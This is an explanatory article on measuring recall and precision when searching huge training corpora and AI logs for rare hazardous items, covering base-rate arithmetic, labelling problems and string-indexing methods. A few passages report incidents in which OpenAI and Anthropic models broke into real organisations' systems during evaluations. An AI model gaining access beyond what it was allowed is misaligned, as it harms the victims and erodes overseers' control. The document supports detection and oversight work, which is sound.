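# Finding hazardous content in training corpora and logs: recall, precision and matching methods

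## The task, its measures and the effect of rarity

A training corpus is the collection of text or images an AI model learns from. Large text corpora come mostly from the open web. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words and fragments of words) for OpenAI's GPT-3. A log is a company's record of what a model did while running: the requests it received, the text it wrote, the commands it ran and the responses it got from other programs. A transcript is the record of a single run. Each document, image or transcript counts as one item.

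Nearly all items in a training corpus or a log are harmless, but a few are hazardous, such as a paper that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, a working password, or a transcript in which a model breaks into a company's server. The task is to find all the hazardous items in a collection too large for anyone to read through.

Recent searches give an idea of the sizes. For EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 experiment in removing hazardous biology from training data, the researchers combed through more than 400 million documents. Altemir Marinas and her colleagues indexed 1.5 terabytes of web text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. Larger still is the store of public datasets on Hugging Face, the site where most openly available training data sits: Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, counted 187 million files there.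 (A petabyte is a thousand terabytes.)

Logs have grown at least as fast. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a search of roughly 481 million transcripts. OpenAI is now searching 50 petabytes of records, month by month, for signs that its agents did things nobody intended, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. These are OpenAI's own figures, reported in The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* and Kitson's (2026) *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, among others. A person reading these records without a break at roughly 240 words a minute would need 66 million years.

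### Who needs every instance

Some developers search a corpus for hazardous documents so they can remove them before training. EleutherAI reasons that users can strip out a model's trained refusals but cannot easily elicit knowledge the model never acquired. Every hazardous document left in the corpus weakens this protection.

Another is the auditor of a dataset that somebody else has released. Until recently auditors mostly took samples. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite one earlier audit that covered 1% of Common Crawl's files, about 81 gigabytes, and another that covered a million random pages. Such samples can show how common a type of content is, provided it is not too rare. They are of little use for removal, since a random 1% of the files will hold only about 1% of the instances. And if the content appears on one page in ten million, a sample of a million pages will most likely contain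 none of it. These limits are a reason to index the whole corpus. Ayrey, whose company sells software for finding leaked credentials, scanned all the public Hugging Face datasets and reports 221,303 different passwords and keys that still worked, across 6,003 datasets. Each works until its owner revokes it, so any that a scan missed would remain open to misuse.

Incident investigators perhaps have the strictest need for recall. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had gained access to the systems of one of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached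 by publication had not noticed the access themselves, so the victims might never have known about it if the review had missed those transcripts.

In ordinary search, the quality of the first few results matters most. Someone who looks up a bread recipe is content with three good pages, and neither learns nor cares that the search engine passed over ten thousand others. But the developer, the auditor and the investigator care about what the search missed, which a list of results does not directly show.

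There are four families of matching methods. The examples here use teapot mending as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. Exact matching flags every item that contains a given string, such as "teapot". Approximate matching also catches near copies and variants, such as "tea-pot" or a known paragraph with a few words changed. Ranked matching orders items by how well they fit a query, and the searcher decides how far down the list to go. Learned matching scores each new item using a model trained on examples that people or other models have labelled as teapot-mending or not.

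For most of these, it is now harder to know how much of the hazardous material a query found, and how much other material it returned, than to run the query quickly. The index that Altemir Marinas and colleagues built takes exact, approximate and ranked queries over the whole 1.5 terabytes, and answers most in milliseconds and all in under two seconds.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

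Any search that either flags an item or leaves it alone has four possible outcomes.

| | The item is hazardous | The item is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The search flags it** | Hit (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| **The search does not flag it** | Miss (false negative) | Correct rejection (true negative) |

All the usual measures are ratios of the counts in these cells:

- Recall = hits / (hits + misses). This is the share of all true instances that the search finds.
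- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of flagged items that are true instances.
- False positive rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections), the share of harmless items that the search flags.
- Prevalence = (hits + misses) / all items, the share of the collection that is hazardous to begin with.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the smaller one, so a search cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on recall alone.

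Many methods produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the searcher flags everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold moves items from the bottom row of the table to the top row, in both columns, so recall and the false positive rate can only rise or stay the same. Flagging everything always gives 100% recall, so high recall alone is little evidence that a method is good.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hazardous, while the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that are flagged. A false positive rate of 1% means that one harmless item in a hundred is flagged, not that one flag in a hundred is wrong. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many harmless items there are. Recall and the false positive rate each use a single column of the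 table, while precision uses the top row, which spans both columns. Adding a million more harmless documents of the usual kind to the corpus therefore lowers precision but leaves recall and the false positive rate unchanged.

### How rarity lowers precision

The size of the drop follows from the definitions. Let the collection hold N items, and write π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. There are πN hazardous items, of which the search finds rπN. There are (1 − π)N harmless items, of which it flags f(1 − π)N. Precision is the first of these flagged groups divided by both together, and N cancels:

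precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that a search covers the 400 million documents of the EleutherAI experiment, that one document in 10,000 is hazardous, and that the search has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Apart from the number of documents, these figures are assumptions chosen for illustration and do not describe EleutherAI's filter.

The search finds 38,000 of the 40,000 hazardous documents. It also flags 1% of the 399,960,000 harmless documents, which is 3,999,600. In total it flags a little over four million documents, of which 38,000 are hazardous, so precision is about 0.9% and F1 is about 0.02. Reviewing every flagged document for one minute would take about 34 person-years, at 2,000 working hours a year.

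For half the flags to be right, the number of false alarms must equal the number of hits. That requires f to equal πr / (1 − π), which is 0.000095, or one false alarm per roughly 10,500 harmless documents. As a rule of thumb, 50% precision needs a false positive rate about as small as the prevalence. The following figures hold recall at 95%.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
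| 1 in 100 | 3,999,600 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 399,960 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39,996 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,000 | 90.5% |

Better recall does almost nothing for precision here. If the search found all 40,000 documents and still flagged 1% of the harmless ones, precision would go from 0.94% to 0.99%. The odds form of the same formula makes the reason plain:

precision / (1 − precision) = (π / (1 − π)) × (r / f)

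The odds that a flagged item is hazardous equal the odds before the search multiplied by r/f, where r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Recall is already close to its maximum of 1, so improving it can raise this ratio by only a few per cent. Lowering the false positive rate can raise it by a factor of ten, or of a thousand.

Precision is much higher when the content is more common. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite an earlier finding that between 2% and 6% of the web pages in Common Crawl contain hate speech. With the same recall and false positive rate, the search from the example would have a precision of 66% at a prevalence of 2% and 86% at 6%. Experience with hate speech filters is therefore a poor guide to searches for material that is hundreds of times rarer.

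The false positive rate f is an average over many kinds of harmless item, although the formula treats it as one fixed number. A search for teapot-mending will almost never flag a football report but will quite often flag a page on glazing pottery, so f is higher for a corpus full of pottery pages than for a corpus of sports news. Precision is also sensitive to prevalence, which is usually unknown before the search. If one in 100,000 documents in the example is actually hazardous, precision is about 0.1%.

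### Axelsson's base-rate argument

This problem arose earlier in computer security. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the same formula to software that reads a computer system's activity records and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how common something is when judging what a positive test means. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

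Axelsson then imagines an installation with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. It produces a million activity records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the prevalence is 20 in a million. Even a detector that catches every intrusion then needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false positive rate, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day (Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events), and about 2% of the alarms are real even when the detector catches every intrusion.

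Axelsson concludes from this that such a system is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, and much less by how well it recognises intrusions. The arithmetic is sound, but the practical conclusion is less certain because it depends on how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Axelsson says that nobody had run experiments on this in computer security. He draws instead on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested to him that most people would lose all faith in an alarm well before half of its signals were false. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) returned to the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and asked researchers to analyse false positives as closely as true ones.

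The same formula applies to corpora and logs. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers produce more records while intrusions probably do not increase at the same rate. Log sizes in 2026 confirm at least the growth in records. His conclusion needs some adjustment, though. A security officer who receives too many false alarms stops believing them, whereas a developer who has to remove every hazardous document is aiming for recall. For the developer, false alarms matter mainly as a side effect, because lowering the threshold to catch the last few instances also flags more harmless documents.

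Each unflagged item can be almost certainly harmless while the collection still contains many hazardous ones. Axelsson calculates that the chance of an event without an alarm being innocent is close to 1 whatever the detector's recall, and sees no cause for concern. That is reasonable for an officer asking about a single event. In the worked example, however, 2,000 hazardous documents remain in the collection even though only one unflagged document in about 198,000 is hazardous. A search with a recall of 50% would leave 20,000 hazardous documents, and still only one unflagged document in about 20,000 would be hazardous.

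### Accuracy, ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Some common measures of a search's quality hide all this. Accuracy is the share of all items that the search classifies correctly, counting both hits and correct rejections. The search in the example has an accuracy of 99.0%. A useless search that flags nothing scores higher, at 99.99%, because it is wrong only about the 40,000 hazardous documents. When nearly everything is harmless, accuracy depends almost entirely on correct rejections.

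The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from radar engineering) is more informative but can still mislead. A tester moves the threshold from strict to lax and plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal. A perfect method reaches the top left corner, and random flagging gives the diagonal. Each rate is calculated within one column of the four-cell table, so the curve is the same whether hazardous items make up half of the collection or one in a million. This is useful for comparing two methods in general, but a drawback for predicting how a method will perform in a given corpus. The search in the example is close to the ideal corner, at 0.01 across and 0.95 up, so the area under its curve, a popular summary with a maximum of 1, is at least 0.94. To reach 50% precision, however, the search would have to lie within about a hundredth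 of a millimetre of the left edge on a graph ten centimetres wide.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same range of thresholds. Random flagging gives a flat line at the prevalence, here 0.0001. Two searches with 95% recall and false positive rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 have almost the same position on the ROC graph, but on the precision-recall graph their precision is 0.9% and 48.7% respectively. Axelsson, as quoted in Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012), similarly advises measuring false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than the number of false alarms that could possibly occur. The worked example has 100 false alarms for every hazardous document in the corpus, which is more useful to know than the false positive rate of 1%.

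A precision-recall curve holds only for the prevalence of its test set. Testers often build test sets that are half hazardous and half harmless, because hazardous examples are hard to find. On such a set, the search from the example would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. Those figures are correct for that set, but in the corpus the same search has a precision of 0.9% and an F1 of 0.02. Readers therefore need to know the prevalence to interpret a high published precision or F1. If the publication also gives recall and the false positive rate, the formula converts the precision or F1 to any other prevalence, subject to the caution about different kinds of harmless item.

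The conversion also needs a precisely measured false positive rate. A test on 1,000 harmless documents is too small to provide one when the hazardous content is rare. A search that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless documents would raise a false alarm in only about one such test in ten, so the tester would usually record a rate of zero and could not tell a search with 50% precision from one with 90%.

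### When low precision is tolerable

A precision of 0.9% may be acceptable if the flagged documents then go through a second check that uses few resources. The first search has cut 400 million documents to four million and raised the prevalence of hazardous documents from 0.01% to 0.9%, which makes the second check much easier. Multi-stage filters are based on this idea.

Anthropic's September search is an extreme case. The first stage searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the three known incidents again, a fourth that Anthropic had found in August, and no others of similar or greater severity. Counting only the seven runs in those four incidents, the first stage had fewer than one true instance per million flags.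 This figure somewhat understates its precision, because many of the flagged transcripts presumably did contain traces of internet access, and because Anthropic does not count the milder cases. Still, no single-stage search could have found these incidents with tolerable precision. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, and half the flags would be correct only if the false positive rate were about that low. The first stage's low precision was tolerable because a model, not a person, read the 9.2 million transcripts.

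Low precision is also tolerable when false alarms do little harm and nobody needs to read them. In the worked example, a developer who drops every flagged document loses 1% of the corpus. EleutherAI found that its first-stage word list, used alone, removed about 10% of the training data with little harm to most measures of general ability, and its researchers came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. But they tested models of only one size (6.9 billion parameters) on a handful of general benchmarks, and a developer who wants a model to be good at biology may well disagree.

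Precision matters more when each flag takes an expert an afternoon to review or leads to an accusation against a user. Some searchers still accept many false alarms in these cases. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations during its review and, according to The News International, prefers to notify when its models' activity exposed a possible weakness, even if it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public.

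In all these cases, the second check or the tolerant recipient deals only with false alarms and cannot recover items that the first search missed. The 2,000 missed documents in the worked example stay in the corpus however good the later stages are, so searchers who need every instance usually set the first stage to flag too much.

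## What counts as a hazardous instance

Recall and precision assume that every item is either hazardous or harmless. Somebody has to decide which, and a request for "every instance of this pattern" can mean at least four things. Suppose that teapot mending is again the hazardous subject, and that the searcher starts from a known paragraph of instructions containing the phrase "fill the crack with lacquer". Another item could count as an instance because it has:

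- the same string: the phrase appears in it, character for character;
- the same content: it gives the same instructions, perhaps in other words or another language;
- the same topic: it is about teapot mending, whether or not it explains how to do it;
- the same use: someone who read it would be better able to mend a teapot.

The table applies these readings to four awkward cases. The news story stands in for a report of an attack.

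| | String | Content | Topic | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook chapter on ceramics with one page on mending | Only if the wording coincides | Yes, on that page | In part | Yes, for a beginner |
| News story about a dealer who sold a mended teapot as undamaged | Possibly | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| Transcript in which a model quotes a request for the instructions and refuses it | Yes, if the request has the phrase | No | Yes | No |
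| Three separate pages on lacquers, drying times and clamps | No | No | Barely | Only together |

In the textbook example, the instance could be the whole chapter or the one page. Short passages can matter a good deal. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents containing occasional French phrases. Anyone labelling those documents by their main language would have called them English. Rathi and Radford therefore label individual tokens, but they point out that a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, so a token's label must depend on its context.

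Whether a refused request for hazardous instructions counts as an instance depends on the purpose of the search. A developer cleaning a corpus can leave the exchange in, since the refusal doesn't contain the instructions. But an investigator who wants to know which users asked for them needs to count the request as an instance.

Labelling items one at a time cannot capture a hazard split across the three separate pages. A searcher could label each component as hazardous, which would produce many more false alarms, or could examine items in combination. A corpus of 400 million documents contains about 80 quadrillion pairs, and far more groups of three. Combinations are easier to examine in logs, since transcripts from the same user or task form natural groups.

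Search software handles the first three readings better than the last. The index that Altemir Marinas and colleagues built supports exact, fuzzy and semantic queries, which correspond roughly to string, content and topic. It also returns the text around each match, so a reviewer can see how the author used the term. No query type corresponds to the last reading, use, which depends on what the reader already knows and can find elsewhere.

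### A taxonomy of harmful web pages

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate web pages that discuss harm from those that promote it. It classifies pages as Safe, Topical or Toxic under five headings: hate and violence, ideological harm (which includes misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. Topical pages treat the subject neutrally, as a news report or clinical guideline does, while Toxic pages encourage the harm or give instructions for it.

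The choice of category has a large effect on the count. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni a prompt with these definitions and ran it on a million pages of FineWeb, a widely used web corpus. It marked 3.9% of them as Toxic and 10.6% as Topical. Someone who wanted everything on the topic would have up to 3.7 times as many instances to find as someone who wanted only the Toxic pages. (Both percentages include the model's errors.)

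Even the Toxic category does not match the use reading. The taxonomy classifies tutorials on ethical hacking (breaking into systems with the owner's permission) as Topical because their purpose is legitimate, but attackers can learn from them too. A developer who wanted to remove whatever helps attackers would need a different boundary between the categories.

To test the prompt, two experts with more than five years' experience of such material independently labelled 491 pages. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

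α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these experts disagreed 23% as often as they would have by chance. If their labels had split evenly between two categories, chance disagreement would be 50%, and they would have disagreed on about one page in nine. That is respectable for a judgement of this kind, but a search that matched one expert on every page would still be wrong on about one page in nine according to the other.

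Most of the pages came from about 50,000 that an earlier, deliberately broad prompt had flagged as possibly harmful, out of a million, so they were not typical of the web. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary pages, but harmful pages that the broad prompt missed had little chance of entering the test. Mendu and colleagues report that the prompt flagged all of the roughly 200 pages they tried it on, but they had found those pages by searching for the taxonomy's topics, which probably made them easy to recognise.

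The final prompt found 79% of Toxic pages overall but only 61% of those in the hate and violence category. The researchers attribute much of the lower figure to news pages that report a hateful statement or incident without endorsing it.

### WMDP-Bio, a stand-in for knowledge nobody should publish

Researchers should not circulate the clearest examples of hazardous biology text, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, including 1,520 on biology (WMDP-Bio). The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge itself. In the teapot example, a question about how lacquer hardens would test a component.

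At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question contained sensitive information, and the team had the whole set assessed against US export controls. The work cost over $200,000.

The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them privately to test whether the public questions were a good substitute. Two models had similar accuracy on the public and private questions, both before and after further training meant to erase hazardous knowledge. This is decent evidence that the public score tracks knowledge of more dangerous material, although it comes from two models and one erasing method. Searchers also need to know whether a filter that finds the documents behind the public questions would find those behind the private ones, which the comparison did not test.

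Li and colleagues consider a low WMDP score a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to put the steps together. Some of the score also reflects test-taking strategy rather than knowledge. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing gets 25%. It therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868 questions.

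A filter needs labelled documents as well as questions. The WMDP team supplied 24,453 biology papers as hazardous examples, including the papers behind the questions, and 66,360 general biology papers for contrast. These became EleutherAI's main labels. They in effect define a hazardous instance by topic, although the filter is meant to prevent misuse. The WMDP team also used keywords to keep papers on the hazardous topics out of the contrast set. This probably removed many of the borderline papers a real corpus would contain, so telling the two sets apart is likely to be easier than finding hazardous papers in a real corpus. EleutherAI acknowledges that it took WMDP-Bio as its target and did not try to define the boundary of acceptable content.

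Another option is to use a subject that anyone may study openly as a stand-in for hazardous content. Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine while trying to keep the rest of biology, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Other researchers can inspect everything in such an experiment. But medicine is a common subject with a large specialized vocabulary, and a method that finds it easily may do worse on a narrow subject that appears in one document in 10,000.

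### Where labels come from

Expert labels are the usual standard, but they are expensive, and experts sometimes disagree, as they did on some of the 491 web pages. Most projects therefore get most of their labels from cheaper sources.

Keyword rules need the fewest resources, but they count text as hazardous whenever it contains a listed string, whatever the text means. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a medical article on suicide prevention that a filter flags because it contains "self-harm". Keyword rules also miss hazardous content that uses words not on the list. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) counts harmful phrases per million tokens of training text and reports that rephrasing the text and adding context greatly reduce the harmful content. But rewording alone will lower a count of fixed phrases, even if the harmful content remains.

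Language models can apply a written definition to millions of items, but the result depends heavily on the model. With the same prompt, recall of Toxic pages was 79% for GPT-4 Omni, 55% for Gemini 2 Flash, 23% for Gemma 2 27B and 3% for a version of DeepSeek's R1. The researchers had tuned the prompt on GPT-4 Omni, so the comparison favours it, and newer models may differ less. They then trained a smaller classifier on GPT-4 Omni's labels. Most of its false alarms were again news reports, an error that came partly from those labels. Its F1 of 0.85 measures agreement with GPT-4 Omni, not with the experts.

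Rathi and Radford labelled a word as medical when it strongly activated internal features of Google's Gemma 2 associated with medicine. They then extended the label to neighbouring words, so that it would cover "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They describe these labels as systematically noisy.

Changing the labels can make the same search look better or worse. EleutherAI's expert labels were almost all for scientific papers, so it had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, label about 75,000 ordinary web documents. When EleutherAI added some of these to the test set, the measured precision of its blocklist (a list of terms whose presence flags a document) fell from 58% to 44%. Recall stayed at 98%, but it could hardly have fallen, because the blocklist had already flagged every added document and so none could count as a miss.

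Synthetic documents are useful when there are no labelled examples. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic had none for *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), so they made test documents by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions and a version without its usual refusals answer WMDP questions. The classifier that scored best on these documents did not help when added to the filter for real training data, and the filtered model even did slightly better on the hazardous questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. EleutherAI stayed closer to real text by having a model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, and kept the original label. Those labels are right only if the rewriting preserved whatever made the paper hazardous.

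### How label errors distort recall

Small labelling errors become serious when hazardous items are rare. Suppose 1 item in 10,000 is hazardous, and a labeller, human or machine, recognises every hazardous item but also wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. A random sample of a million items will contain about 100 hazardous items. The labeller will mark these and about 1,000 harmless ones, so harmless items will outnumber hazardous ones by about ten to one among those marked.

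A perfect search of this sample would flag exactly the 100 hazardous items. The labels mark 1,100 items as hazardous, so its measured recall would be 100/1,100, or about 9%. A much worse search that repeated all of the labeller's mistakes would have a measured recall of 100%.

In general, the measured recall of a perfect search equals the labeller's precision, which falls as hazardous items become rarer, just as a search's precision does. For a perfect search to have a measured recall of 90% in this example, the labeller could wrongly mark at most about one in 90,000 harmless items as hazardous. Few people or models are that reliable. A test set that is half hazardous and half harmless again hides the problem, because the example's original labeller would then give a perfect search a measured recall of 99.9%.

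An expert can correct most of this by rereading the 1,100 marked items, which is far less work than reading the million. But rereading them won't find hazardous items the labeller failed to mark. If the labeller misses items at random, the measured recall of a search stays roughly right. Often, though, the labeller and the search miss the same items. Suppose that 60 of the 100 hazardous items use familiar wording, the other 40 paraphrase it, and both the labeller and the search find only the first 60. With no false labels, measured recall is 100%, but true recall is 60%. This is a real risk when the same model, or two models with similar training, do both jobs.

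Bad labels also weaken any filter trained on them. Rathi and Radford found that their filtering was highly sensitive to label noise. However, lowering the threshold could still turn a poor classifier into an effective filter when they trained the model with enough compute.

### Can recall have a value if nobody agrees on the target?

One might object that recall is undefined if experts disagree about which items are hazardous. Recall is the share of all true instances that a search finds, and without agreement there is no definite total.

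Recall has a definite value relative to a written definition of "hazardous" and a labelling procedure, which together specify the unit, which reading applies, who labels, and how the labellers settle disagreements. Without these, it seems to have none. A recall of 90% means that the search found 90% of the items that the procedure would mark as hazardous. A team with a different definition may get a different figure from the same search and corpus, without either team being wrong.

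A weakness of the reply is that a searcher can raise recall by narrowing the definition. If an instance is defined as any item containing "fill the crack with lacquer", an exact search for the phrase has a recall of 100% but may miss most of the instructions for mending teapots. So the searcher also needs a reason to think the definition covers the danger, and labels cannot provide one.

One way to check the labels for a corpus is to train a model on the filtered text and test what it can do. Rathi and Radford accept that their labels are a proxy, since some text improves a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge. Their largest filtered models still scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, which suggests that the labels covered most of what mattered for those exams. This check requires a training run and has no direct equivalent for logs.

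### Examples that are illegal or secret to hold

Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, so an ordinary dataset auditor cannot collect examples for a test set or look at a suspected match to confirm it. Auditors rely on hash lists, which contain codes that authorised organisations compute from known images. They can therefore measure recall only against the images on those lists.

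A well-labelled collection of the most dangerous papers would be valuable to an attacker. Li and colleagues kept their 122 sensitive questions private, and EleutherAI chose not to release its dataset of filtered pretraining data. Both decisions look sensible, but they prevent outsiders from checking the labels and leave public test sets with the milder material, so a method's recall on those sets may be quite different from its recall on the worst material. Those who hold the private examples can run the test themselves and publish only the score, as Li and colleagues did. Outsiders then learn how often a method fails but not on which examples, so they can do little to correct it.

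## Exact matching of strings and word lists

A computer can settle one of the four readings without anyone's judgement, because the characters "teapot" either occur in an item or don't. The obvious method is to search every item from beginning to end, which is slow on a large corpus and much slower if the searcher repeats it for each of a thousand terms. The searcher can save work by looking for all the terms in a single pass, or by building an index once so that later searches read almost none of the text.

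### Scanning for many terms in one pass

Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published the standard method for finding all the listed terms in a single reading of the text in 1975. Their algorithm arranges the terms in a tree, in which terms with the same beginning share a branch. Each point in the tree has a fallback link, which the search follows when the next character in the text doesn't fit. The link leads to the longest ending of the matched characters that is also the beginning of a listed term.

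Suppose the list is "teapot", "pot" and "potter", and the text contains "teapotter". After six letters, the program has found "teapot" and the "pot" at the end of it. The next letter is "t", and no term continues "teapot" with a "t", so the program follows the fallback link to "pot". "Potter" continues "pot" with a "t", so the program goes on to match the rest of "potter" without rereading any letters. The search time depends on the length of the text and the number of matches, and hardly at all on the number of terms, though a longer list needs more memory.

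A regular expression describes a set of strings. In the pattern `tea[- ]?pots?`, the brackets list the characters allowed at that point, and a question mark makes whatever comes just before it optional, so the pattern matches "teapot", "tea-pot", "tea pot" and their plurals. Regular expressions are most useful for strings whose form is known but whose content is not, such as the network addresses that Anthropic looked for in the first stage of its September search. A pattern for network addresses may also match other strings, because four numbers separated by full stops can be an address or a program's version number.

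### The inverted index

An inverted index works like the index at the back of a book. For each word, it lists the documents that contain it and usually the word's positions within them. Suppose a corpus contains three documents: (1) "mend the teapot", (2) "fill the teapot" and (3) "mend the fence". The entry for "teapot" is 1, 2 and the entry for "mend" is 1, 3, so a search for both words only has to compare these lists to find document 1. To find a phrase, the program also checks that the words' positions are consecutive.

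Whoever builds an inverted index decides what counts as a word, whether capitals matter and whether "teapots" gets its own entry, and later searches are limited by these choices. Searching for part of a word is awkward because the entries are whole words. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project that indexed 35 terabytes of text with Elasticsearch, a search engine that uses inverted indexes, and gives the index's size as about twice that of the text.

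### The suffix array and infini-gram

A suffix array can find any string, whether it is part of a word or a phrase of any length. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. The table lists every suffix of "banana" in alphabetical order, with "$" as an end mark that sorts before all letters. The last column is used later.

| Row | Suffix | Starts at position | Character before it |
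|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ | 7 | a |
| 2 | a$ | 6 | n |
| 3 | ana$ | 4 | n |
| 4 | anana$ | 2 | b |
| 5 | banana$ | 1 | $ |
| 6 | na$ | 5 | a |
| 7 | nana$ | 3 | a |

The suffix array is the column of positions: 7, 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. The program doesn't need to store the suffixes themselves, because it can look up each one in the text from its position.

Every occurrence of "ana" begins some suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other. The program first checks the middle row, row 4, which begins with "ana". It then checks row 2, halfway up, which comes too early in the alphabet, and row 3, which matches, so the block begins at row 3. Searching downward in the same way, it finds that rows 6 and 5 both come too late, so the block ends at row 4. "Ana" therefore occurs twice, at positions 4 and 2. Each comparison roughly halves the rows that remain, so doubling the length of the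 text adds only one comparison. For a trillion positions, the program needs about 40 comparisons to find each end of the block.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built suffix arrays for four open corpora with a total of 5 trillion tokens. The arrays sort the positions of tokens, not characters. Each token takes two bytes and each position five, so the index needs seven bytes per token, 3.5 times the size of the tokenized text. The array for one corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days to build on a single machine with 128 processors and filled 10 terabytes of disk. Counting a string in that corpus takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and the time barely changes as the string grows from two tokens to a thousand.

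### The FM-index and infini-gram mini

The FM-index, which Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini introduced in 2000, needs much less space. It keeps the last column of the table, a count of each character and a small sample of the positions. A search for "ana" then runs backwards from the final letter:

1. The text has one end mark and three a's, so the suffixes that begin with "a" must be in rows 2 to 4.
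2. In those rows the last column reads n, n, b. Two of the three a's therefore follow an "n", and "na" occurs twice. These are the first and second "n" in the column, and they correspond to the first and second rows that begin with "n", rows 6 and 7.
3. In rows 6 and 7 the column reads a, a. These are the second and third "a" in the column, and they correspond to the second and third rows that begin with "a", rows 3 and 4. So "ana" occurs twice.

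The correspondence holds because the rows that begin with "n" are sorted by what follows the "n", and the n's in the last column are in the same order. The program can follow this correspondence from row to row to spell out the whole text backwards, so it doesn't need a separate copy of the text. The last column also compresses well. If the program needs a position outside the sample, it steps back through the text until it reaches a sampled one.

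With this structure, Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of web text in a system called infini-gram mini. Indexing took 50 days on one machine and would have taken 19 hours on 75 machines. The index is 44% of the size of the text, but queries are slower. Counting a string of up to ten characters takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting a string of 1,000 characters takes 5 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days.

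*Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) reports that infini-gram mini has since grown to 83 terabytes and needs a twelfth of the storage of the original infini-gram. That storage saving looks overstated. For the Pile, a widely used open corpus, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists 383 billion tokens and infini-gram mini's lists 1.31 terabytes of text, or about 3.4 bytes of text per token. The original index uses seven bytes per token, so it is about twice the size of the text, and the saving is closer to a factor of five. A factor of about twelve would be right for a suffix array with a pointer for every character, which takes six times the size of the text.

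Both systems count matches faster than they retrieve them. In an example from infini-gram mini's documentation, the string "University of Washington" occurs 893,632 times in the web crawl of January 2025, and the count took half a second. But by Xu and colleagues' timings, retrieving even ten characters of text around one match takes about 1.1 seconds, so retrieving all the matches one after another would take 11 days. The crawl's text is about 9 terabytes, and the disks in their tests can deliver 1.2 gigabytes a second, so a program could read the whole crawl in a little over two hours if its processors kept up.

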